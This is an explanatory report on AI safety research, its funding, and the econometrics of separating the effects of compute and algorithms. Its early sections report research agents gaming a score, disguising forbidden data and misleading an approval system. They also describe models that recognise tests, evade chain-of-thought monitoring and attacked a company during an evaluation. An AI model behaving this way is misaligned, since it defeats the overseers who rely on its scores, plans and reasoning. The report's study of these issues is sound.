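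The largest study so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions.

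The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes. For each benchmark,

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, while the ordinary average would be 0.57. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

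The agents found an acceptable method for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

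For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the best favors lucky measurements. The scoring rule probably widened the gap too, because a single disappointing benchmark result reduced a human idea's score to zero and its inventor could not fix it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero.

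The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which results are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20 percent. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best of those proposals.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting chips. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Even if human ideas are better on average than this comparison suggests, agents can test far more ideas for the same money.

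In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version's Petri score was 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score, so this was not an independent test. The released model's training also had to address far more than ten failures.

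Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure. New or rare failures may have no benchmark. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes. They therefore expect that automated safety research could progress more slowly than automated capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

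A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. Other agents disguised forbidden training data or misled the system that had to approve their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to hide the cheating. More capable agents might hide it better, which would make the researchers' own tools a safety problem.

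### Properties that can get worse

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model with this ability may behave well only during the test. If evaluation awareness grows with capability, safety research gets harder as models improve. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) lists it among the reasons to distrust overall safety scores.

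*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' ability to tell tests from ordinary use grows with model size, following a power law. Later studies cast doubt on this. They score how well a model, or a program reading its internal states, can make this distinction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. Ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17.

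*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the figure for evaluation awareness in Google's Gemma 2 models fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose, fell and partly recovered. So evaluation awareness does not automatically increase with size, at least among open models, and how developers train a model seems to matter more. The open models in these studies are much weaker than the best commercial ones. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish about GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, released in September 2026.

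Monitorability is a separate concern. Developers use other models to check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

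OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests indicated that Astra-class models can evade monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign that they hide messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so a newer model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does.

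It is unclear whether greater capability caused the loss. Fortune describes reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other developers adopting the technique. If this design caused the loss, developers could avoid some of it by choosing a different one. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, which should make those steps more informative.

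In Ren and colleagues' data, resistance to sycophancy and lack of weapons knowledge fell most clearly as capability rose. A model that learns more biology and chemistry is almost bound to learn more about weapons. Targeted training has been effective at reducing sycophancy, so its earlier rise with capability was not inevitable.

### What dedicated safety work adds

The automated alignment study also supports the second view. Each agent worked on a model of fixed size and had to preserve the model's general abilities, so the improvement in safety came from safety training rather than greater capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerability much more than general capability progress would predict.

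People also had to choose the study's ten failures, select and check the benchmarks, and design safeguards against cheating. This work mattered because when agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their methods did not carry over to new tests. If agents become good at raising any safety score they are given, the scarce input will be researchers who can devise good measures of safety.

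*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists where more money would help. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 rated at least one of 105 technical research areas. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. All but one gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions.

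Oversight and monitoring of agents received nine ratings, averaging 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for the effect of money. The area with the highest combined score had only three or four ratings. Respondents considered eight other areas important but too large for $10 million, including protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and understanding how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend subsidised access to the best models, and training programmes to address the shortage of skilled researchers.

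The survey records only what experts expect money to achieve. Respondents chose which areas to rate according to their own expertise, and most of the people invited had published in those areas. They know the problems well but also have reasons to think their own field deserves more funding.

### From grants to researchers and results

Funding reaches safety research by several routes, and the studies described above show some of them. Chen and Zhang did their work on automated alignment in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which trains and supports safety researchers. The philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported one of Desai's co-authors, and Desai did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft. The team's measurements took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's chips in 2024, this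 would cost about $1,600 to $3,200. For studies like this one, skilled people probably cost much more than chips.

Few people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He added up the staff of organisations known to work on AI safety, so his figures can miss academics and engineers who do similar work under another name. His estimate for technical safety work doubled in three years, which is growth of about 26 percent a year, while the total staff of leading AI laboratories at least doubled every year.

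Total funding is harder to estimate because grants and developers' internal budgets are reported in different places, and developers seldom report safety spending separately. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million through one call for proposals on technical safety research. That was about 0.5 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that year. The comparison gives only a sense of scale because it covers one call by one funder.

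Training programmes are meant to turn such grants into researchers. MATS, one of the best known, says that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety. That figure doesn't measure the programme's effect, because MATS selects applicants who already want to do that work. Suppose a grant pays for 100 places and 80 graduates go into safety, but 50 of them would have done so anyway, so the programme adds 30 researchers. If 10 of those 30 take jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the field gains only 20. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out would give a better estimate of how many graduates would have gone into safety anyway, but not of how many took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled.

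The most prominent promise a developer has made to support safety research was about compute. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI has not published how much compute the team received.

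Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, it would quickly have mattered less, because it covered 20 percent of a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's compute grew more than 16-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If the pledge was for 20 percent of what the company had at the start of that period, it would equal about 1.2 percent of the total at the end. The true share could be higher, since "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

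Developers also use compute for safety outside research. OpenAI now runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and says this takes a significant amount of compute but gives no figure. Using more compute for this kind of monitoring may protect users without producing any new safety research, so a single total for "safety compute" would combine research with monitoring.

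Access to models has no common unit of measurement, but it determines which experiments people can do. Only researchers working with Anthropic could train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues, independent researchers, had to test commercial models through the developers' online services. They warn that others may not be able to repeat their measurements exactly, because developers can change the model behind a service.

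### Effort, results and reduced risk

More grants, researchers or chips are evidence of effort. They reduce risk only if several further steps succeed, and the available measures are weaker for each successive step.

| Step | What analysts can count | What they would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money granted or spent | What recipients would have done without it |
| Training | Graduates who work in safety | How many would have worked there anyway |
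| Research | Papers, methods and benchmark gains | Whether the results hold outside the tests |
| Use by developers | Models trained or monitored with a method | How much harm it prevents |

In principle, we could estimate the effect of funding on risk by multiplying the elasticities along this path, as the models of capability do. But no study has estimated the whole path, and there is no agreed unit for measuring its last step, from results to harm prevented.

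The automated alignment study comes closest to measuring an effect at the research step, because it compares the same model before and after safety training. But closing 85 percent of a benchmark gap for deception does not mean preventing 85 percent of the harm that deception would cause. The study used Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and little of that harm would come from a model like it. The risk depends much more on whether developers of the most capable models adopt such methods and whether the methods still work on those models in situations that no benchmark covers.

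## Why effects are hard to estimate when developers choose the intermediate variables

A developer decides how much compute to use, how many people to hire and which data to buy after seeing how well its algorithms work. Suppose a developer's trial runs show that it has found an unusually good training method, so it uses much more compute than its rivals to train its next model. That model will be better because of both the method and the extra compute. An outsider who knows only how much compute was used will attribute the whole gain to compute.

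Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, described the same problem for ordinary firms, which choose their inputs using knowledge of their own productivity that analysts lack. These choices are endogenous, meaning that they depend on unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome.

Developers' choices about variables such as training compute could distort many of the elasticity estimates in this debate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used a regression across released models to estimate the response of capability to training compute at 6.5. If developers with better methods also ran larger training runs, the true figure is lower. AI would then have to contribute more to research than Cunningham and colleagues calculated before progress could accelerate by itself.

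### Compute and successful papers

Academic publishing offers a simple example of an association that doesn't establish an effect. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether researchers with more computing power do more influential work. It covers 5,889 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, out of 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Rejected and withdrawn papers from one of the conferences, ICLR, bring the total to 6,517. The study also includes a survey of 229 first authors.

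The number of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, correlated only modestly with how often other researchers cited a paper. Total computing speed, which also reflects how fast each chip is, correlated more strongly. But as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, a famous university can afford more chips, and people may cite its papers because of its reputation or contacts.

The way conferences select papers could bias the result the other way. Suppose reviewers accept papers that have either a clever idea or large experiments. Accepted papers that used few chips will then tend to have cleverer ideas. If clever ideas attract citations, compute will look less useful than it is. Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones would help, but only ICLR publishes its rejections. Rejected papers there used less compute on average, although the two groups' compute use overlapped almost completely.

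The compute figures are also incomplete. Only 16.5 percent of the papers gave a number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the first author's own report for 140 papers. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 percent of cases and fewer in 15 percent. Some authors had left experiments out of their papers, so published figures can omit the compute used for experiments that might have led to a better idea.

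### Hidden differences in algorithm quality

Similar problems arise when analysts compare released models. Whitfill examined the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues. Their equation lets algorithms improve over time at one steady rate, which implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how much better or worse a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that date. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill ignores model size and the minimum possible loss, so the amount of training data is the only measure of scale:

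ln L = ln B − β ln D − βgt − βε

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens and t is the date. β measures how much the loss falls as data increases, and g is the rate at which better methods make the same data more effective. The analyst wants to know g but cannot observe ε, so fits the equation without ε.

The resulting error depends on whether laboratories with more data also have better hidden algorithms. Let k be the average rise in ε when a dataset is one unit larger, in logarithms, than is normal for its date. Let s be the yearly growth of ln D. In a large sample, Whitfill's results amount to

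estimated β = β(1 + k)

estimated g = (g − ks)/(1 + k).

If k is positive, models trained on more data also tend to have better hidden algorithms. The analyst then attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and overestimates β. This lowers the estimate of progress in two ways. Because datasets grew over the years, an inflated β attributes too much of the improvement over time to data and leaves too little for better methods. The analyst then divides the remainder by β to express it as an equivalent amount of data, so an inflated β lowers the estimate again. If k is negative, both errors are reversed and the analyst overestimates progress.

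Either sign of k is plausible. A company with an enormous dataset may also have the best engineers for processing it, which would make k positive. But a company with better algorithms may need only a modest amount of data to release the leading model and have little reason to use more, which would make k negative. GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, fits the second pattern, though one pair of models can't establish a correlation.

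To estimate how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection. Whitfill took a β of 0.37 from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected Chinchilla fit, set the true g at 45 percent a year, and generated the hidden differences between laboratories at random. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The formula above gives almost the same figures if k is 0.25 or −0.25 and s is 0.95. Whitfill warns against relying on the exact size of the bias, because it depends on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories, which nobody has measured.

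Two estimates of β give a clue about the direction of the bias. The Chinchilla experiments, which are free of this bias, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04 from released models. If hidden quality caused the difference, k is negative, and dividing by a β nine times too small would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

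Whitfill's own equations suggest that hidden quality cannot be the main reason. Reducing β from 0.37 to 0.04 would require a k of about −0.89. With datasets growing as in the simulation, that k would produce an estimated g of about 7.8 even if methods had not improved at all. Ho and colleagues estimated g at only about 0.9, so methods would have had to get worse every year for k to be −0.89.

A difference between the two equations could explain much more of the gap. The Chinchilla equation includes a minimum loss, E, and its 0.37 describes only how fast the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks. Whitfill also includes an E when writing Ho and colleagues' equation, but the version described earlier omits it because their data were insufficient to estimate it precisely. Without E, the coefficients describe the loss as a whole. The Chinchilla model's total loss was 1.98, of which limited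 data accounted for about 0.075. One percent more data would reduce that part by 0.37 percent but the total by only about 0.014 percent. An equation without E could therefore give a coefficient far below 0.37 even if developers had chosen their data at random. Whitfill's general objection still stands, but the ninefold figure is not a reliable estimate of the bias.

### Controlling for algorithms

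If someone assigned compute to laboratories at random, compute would be unrelated to hidden quality, and a simple comparison would give its total effect. It would still be hard to separate the direct effect of larger training runs from the indirect effect through better algorithms. Many analysts would try to do this by comparing laboratories whose algorithms are equally efficient (controlling for algorithms), but this can give the wrong answer.

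Take the earlier worked example, in which capability had an elasticity of 1 to training compute and 1 to algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency had an elasticity of 0.5 to compute. Now add a hidden skill, q, which raises algorithmic efficiency and also raises capability in other ways. For instance, a skilled team may be better at post-training, which measures of pre-training efficiency miss. The equations are

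ln A = 0.5 ln T + q

ln C = ln T + ln A + q,

where T is all of a laboratory's compute, A is its algorithmic efficiency and C is its capability. Suppose a lottery decides T, so that T has no relationship with q. A regression of ln C on ln T alone then gives 1.5, the correct total effect.

To isolate the direct effect, the analyst adds ln A to the regression. The first equation implies that q = ln A − 0.5 ln T. Substituting this into the second gives

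ln C = ln T + ln A + (ln A − 0.5 ln T) = 0.5 ln T + 2 ln A.

The regression therefore estimates the direct effect of compute as 0.5 and the effect of algorithms as 2, when both are really 1. The indirect effect appears to be 0.5 × 2 = 1 instead of 0.5. The direct and indirect effects still add up to the correct total of 1.5, and the equation fits the data perfectly, so the analyst cannot tell from either that the split is wrong.

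Two imaginary laboratories show where the error comes from:

| | Compute (T) | Skill (e^q) | Efficiency (A = √T × e^q) | Capability (C = T × A × e^q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Laboratory 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Both laboratories have an efficiency of 2, so an analyst who controls for algorithms will compare them. But Laboratory 1 reached that efficiency with a quarter of the compute because its staff are more skilled, and their skill also raises its capability in other ways. Laboratory 2 has four times the compute and should be four times as capable, but it is only twice as capable. The lottery had removed the link between compute and skill, and comparing laboratories with equal algorithms created a new one.

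The error shrinks if algorithms also vary for reasons unrelated to skill. If skill accounted for only half of the variation in efficiency among laboratories with equal compute, and luck for the rest, the regression would estimate the direct effect at 0.75. Such errors matter for policy. An official who relied on the original estimate would think that a third of compute's effect came directly from training runs, when the true share is two thirds, and would underestimate the effect of capping those runs.

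### The assumption behind mediation analysis

Statisticians call the attempt to separate direct from indirect effects mediation analysis. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, prove that it works under a condition they call sequential ignorability. Applied to compute and algorithms, the condition has two parts:

1. Among laboratories with the same recorded characteristics, compute varies as if by lottery.
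2. Among laboratories with the same characteristics and the same compute, the quality of algorithms also varies as if by lottery.

If both parts hold and the relationships are linear, the indirect effect is the effect of compute on algorithms multiplied by the effect of algorithms on capability. Randomly assigning compute guarantees only the first part. The second part fails in the example because, among laboratories with equal compute, those with better algorithms also have more skilled staff.

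Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment from political psychology. Researchers showed 136 students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order report rated public order as more important (5.43 compared with 4.75) and were less tolerant of the Klan's speeches (2.59 compared with 3.13). These results don't establish that concern about public order made students less tolerant, because the researchers assigned only the reports at random, not the attitudes. Conservative students, for example, might have cared more about order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, which would hide part of the effect.

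The second part of the condition is even harder to meet in AI, because compute affects more than just the algorithms. A laboratory with more chips may attract better researchers, who then improve its algorithms and also improve its models in other ways. Adding staff quality to the regression wouldn't fix this, even if the analyst had a record of every new employee. Imai and colleagues explain that when compute influences the confounding factor, adjusting for that factor identifies the two effects only with a further assumption. A common one is that the direct effect of compute is the same however good the algorithms are.

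That assumption looks doubtful if some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

When compute is plentiful relative to algorithms, this reduces to C = A × T, and capability has an elasticity of 1 to each. When compute is scarce, it reduces to C = T², so the elasticity to compute is 2 and better algorithms do not increase capability. A study of laboratories with plentiful compute would therefore find a different direct effect from a study of laboratories with scarce compute, even if both were correct.

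No test can confirm sequential ignorability, even in a randomised experiment. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the answer would change with the strength of a hidden factor. In the example, let w be the effect of skill on capability that does not pass through measured efficiency. An analyst whose regression gave 0.5 could calculate that the true direct effect is 0.5 + 0.5w. If people who know the laboratories well think that w lies between 0 and 1, the direct effect lies between 0.5 and 1. This range is wide, but it includes the correct answer, which the original estimate did not.

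### Methods from the study of firms

Economists have developed ways to infer a firm's hidden productivity from its behaviour. The best-known method comes from *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996). If more productive firms invest more, then of two firms with equal capital, the one that invests more is the more productive. An analyst can then use investment to control for hidden productivity.

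The method also relies on timing. The online textbook *Production Functions and Productivity* writes a firm's productivity, ω, as

ω(this year) = g(ω(last year)) + ξ,

where the function g gives the part that the firm could have predicted and ξ is a surprise. If the firm chose this year's capital a year ago, that choice could not have been a response to ξ. The analyst therefore looks for the elasticity of capital that makes the surprises unrelated to the amount of capital.

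Olley and Pakes report that these corrections gave markedly different and more plausible estimates than traditional methods. They also found that productivity in the industry rose mainly because capital moved to the more productive plants. Similarly, the average efficiency of the AI field could rise without any developer improving, if chips move to the developers with the best algorithms.

The timing assumption is more realistic for a laboratory's total compute than for how it divides that compute. Developers order many of their chips well in advance, so this year's discoveries can only partly affect this year's total. But a laboratory can move chips from experiments to a training run as soon as the experiments go well. The method is therefore better for estimating the total effect of compute than for separating the direct effect from the indirect one.

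Investment is also a weaker signal of quality in AI than in telecommunications equipment. Two laboratories with equally good algorithms may invest very different amounts because one has richer backers. *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables* (Levinsohn and Petrin, 2000) uses intermediate inputs, such as materials, in place of investment. The closest equivalent in AI may be the compute a laboratory spends on experiments. But a laboratory may experiment more because its methods are promising or because they have stopped working, so experimental compute isn't a clear signal either.

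There are also few leading developers, and they keep most of their inputs secret. Comparing each developer only with its own past would remove any lasting differences in skill. But Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied about 41-fold even after they adjusted for the developer, so much of the hidden variation would remain. Errors in the compute figures would also matter more, because changes within one company are smaller than differences between companies. Griliches and Mairesse describe the same trade-off for ordinary firms in *Production Functions*. To avoid the problem of endogenous inputs, researchers used thinner and thinner slices of data, which made their other problems worse.

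### Instruments and export controls

An instrument is a source of variation that changes an input and affects the outcome only through that input. Whitfill suggests looking for one that changes compute but not the quality of algorithms. Suppose a construction accident delays a data centre and leaves a laboratory with 20 percent less compute than it had planned. If its next model is 28 percent less capable than it would otherwise have been, the elasticity of capability to compute is about

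ln(0.72)/ln(0.80) ≈ 1.5.

The accident helps because it had nothing to do with how good the laboratory's algorithms were. To estimate what the model would have achieved without the delay, the analyst would need to compare the laboratory with similar ones that had no delay.

This method gives the total effect of compute, because the laboratory loses compute for experiments as well as for training. The analyst cannot use the same accident to find the effect of algorithms, because compute also affects capability directly. In the example with hidden skill, a one percent change in compute changes capability by 1.5 percent and algorithmic efficiency by 0.5 percent. Dividing 1.5 by 0.5 would give algorithms an effect of 3, three times the true figure. To separate the two paths, the analyst needs a second instrument that changes algorithms but not compute.

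Prices are another possible instrument. Whitfill and Wu used differences in the relative price of researchers and compute to study whether one can replace the other, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

Chip export controls are a possible source of a larger change. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later tightened the rules. Government officials, not the developers, made these decisions. An analyst could calculate how much Chinese models improved after the rules compared with before, subtract the same figure for American models, and divide the result by the corresponding difference in compute.

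This calculation assumes that, without the controls, the two countries' models would have kept improving at the same relative rates as before. This is hard to believe because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first controls, and investors then put far more money into AI. If American developers got more of that money for reasons unrelated to the controls, the comparison would overstate the effect of losing chips.

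Analysts also can't easily tell how much compute Chinese developers lost, because developers could stockpile chips, rent them abroad or buy versions that stayed just within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one such chip, the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. If an analyst overestimates the loss in log compute by a factor of two, the estimated elasticity will be half the true one.

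Chinese developers can also learn from foreign papers and models. If copying made up for half of the lost capability, again measured in logarithms, an elasticity of 1.5 would look like 0.75. That lower figure might correctly describe the effect of one country losing access to chips while the rest of the world continues. It would understate the effect of a worldwide shortage, when there would be less new work to copy.

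Developers who are short of chips also have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect this response to any lasting limit on compute. The response doesn't make the controls a bad instrument, because the shortage of compute causes it, but it does reduce the total effect. But if Beijing responded to the controls by giving AI companies more money for staff, the controls would affect capability through a route other than compute, and the estimate would be wrong.

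Export controls are therefore better evidence about their own effects than about the elasticity of capability with respect to compute. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 would be an even weaker instrument, because the company paused in response to its own models' behavior.

### Assigning staff and compute at random

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute. In the simplest version, a lottery puts each team in one of four groups:

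| | Usual compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| Usual staff | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Double staff | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing Groups 1 and 2 shows how compute affects research output when staff numbers stay the same. Comparing Groups 3 and 4 shows the same effect for larger teams, so the laboratory would learn whether extra compute helps more when there are more people to use it.

Cunningham and colleagues note that such an experiment would be expensive, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose research output has an elasticity of 0.5 to compute, so that doubling compute raises output by about 41 percent, and that a team one standard deviation above the average produces 2.7 times as much as the average team. By the usual formula, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would need about 130 teams with the usual compute and 130 with double. If the laboratory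 could halve the standard deviation, for instance by accounting for each team's past results, it would need about 65 teams in total, which may still be more than most laboratories have.

If a team with extra chips finds a better method and shares it with the other teams, they improve too, and the measured effect of compute falls. The laboratory could forbid sharing during the experiment, but that would slow its own research. Teams with less compute might also borrow chips or put off the projects that need the most compute, much as programmers in METR's 2026 experiment held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

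Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper version that replaces the human staff with AI agents. A laboratory can start hundreds of identical agents from the same point, give each one a random compute budget and keep them from sharing results. This would remove most of the variation between teams. However, the results would show how agents use compute, which may differ from how people use it. In the contest to speed up training, METR's agents ran out of useful ideas much sooner than people did.

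Randomly assigning compute to research teams would not be enough to separate compute's direct effect on capability from its indirect effect through the algorithms they choose. Experimenters would also have to assign the algorithms. They could train models with an old and a new algorithm, each at several sizes. Researchers' skill could then not influence which algorithm is used with which amount of compute. The results would give the direct effect of compute for each algorithm, and any difference between these effects would show how much the new algorithm's benefit depends on scale. The most important sizes to test are also the most expensive, and only a few companies could afford them.

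### Asking research managers

The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey that would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. The answers are easy to convert into elasticities. For example, if a manager expects 1.4 times the progress from double the compute, the elasticity is ln(1.4)/ln(2) ≈ 0.49.

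Managers know things outside analysts don't, including which ideas are waiting for compute and how good the unreleased algorithms are. The questions are also more concrete than those in Grace and colleagues' survey, where respondents had to imagine the effect of half as much algorithmic progress over the previous decade. But "progress" would still need a definition, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency over the next year. Otherwise, one manager might answer about finished experiments and another about better models.

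The answers would still be opinions, and a manager who wants more chips has a reason to say that the team is short of them. People can also misjudge their own work, as the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment did. Laboratories could check the answers with little extra work, because they already move compute between teams. They could ask managers to predict the effect of each move beforehand, then compare the predictions with what the teams achieve.

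## Whether more computing power causes better algorithms

Analysts usually treat compute and ideas as separate when comparing them, and tend to credit researchers for the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If compute growth produced much of that efficiency, part of the credit belongs to compute. Slower compute growth would then slow progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and through smaller gains in efficiency.

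More compute can raise efficiency in two ways. Some known methods save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, so developers get more out of them by scaling up. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which may reveal new methods. A policy that capped the size of training runs would stop developers from scaling up known methods, but researchers could still make discoveries in small experiments.

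### Looking for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to trace the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Gundlach's team takes this gain to cover 2012 to 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which measure what a component contributes by removing or replacing it. They used a small transformer and varied five things, including how the model keeps track of word order and which procedure adjusts its parameters during training. Each version was trained to the same loss, and the compute this took was measured. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5.

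They then combined these changes with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time. Together, the changes reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly overlap.

Some innovations were hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, save a factor of about 2. Better datasets save a factor of about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens save about 1.6. Together these factors multiply to just under 10, which brings the total to about 76 and leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

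### Methods that save more at larger scale

The ablations used very little compute, so they would miss any benefit that appears only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text. They subtracted a minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = a × F^(−α),

where L is the loss and F is training compute. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

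| Design | a | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Because the LSTM has a smaller α, no single number describes the transformer's advantage. To match a modern transformer trained with compute F, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows in proportion to

F^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ F^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold among the weaker models to 29-fold among the stronger ones. Algorithmic efficiency measured against the LSTM therefore rises with training compute, with an elasticity of 0.39, even if nobody invents anything after the transformer.

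The two kinds of transformer have nearly the same α, so the later components save about the same share of compute at every size. Changing the procedure that adjusts the parameters also made little difference to α.

The other gain that depends on scale comes from Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier guidance had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Assuming that the original Chinchilla equation is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that following Chinchilla instead of Kaplan reduces the computing needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³.

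### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

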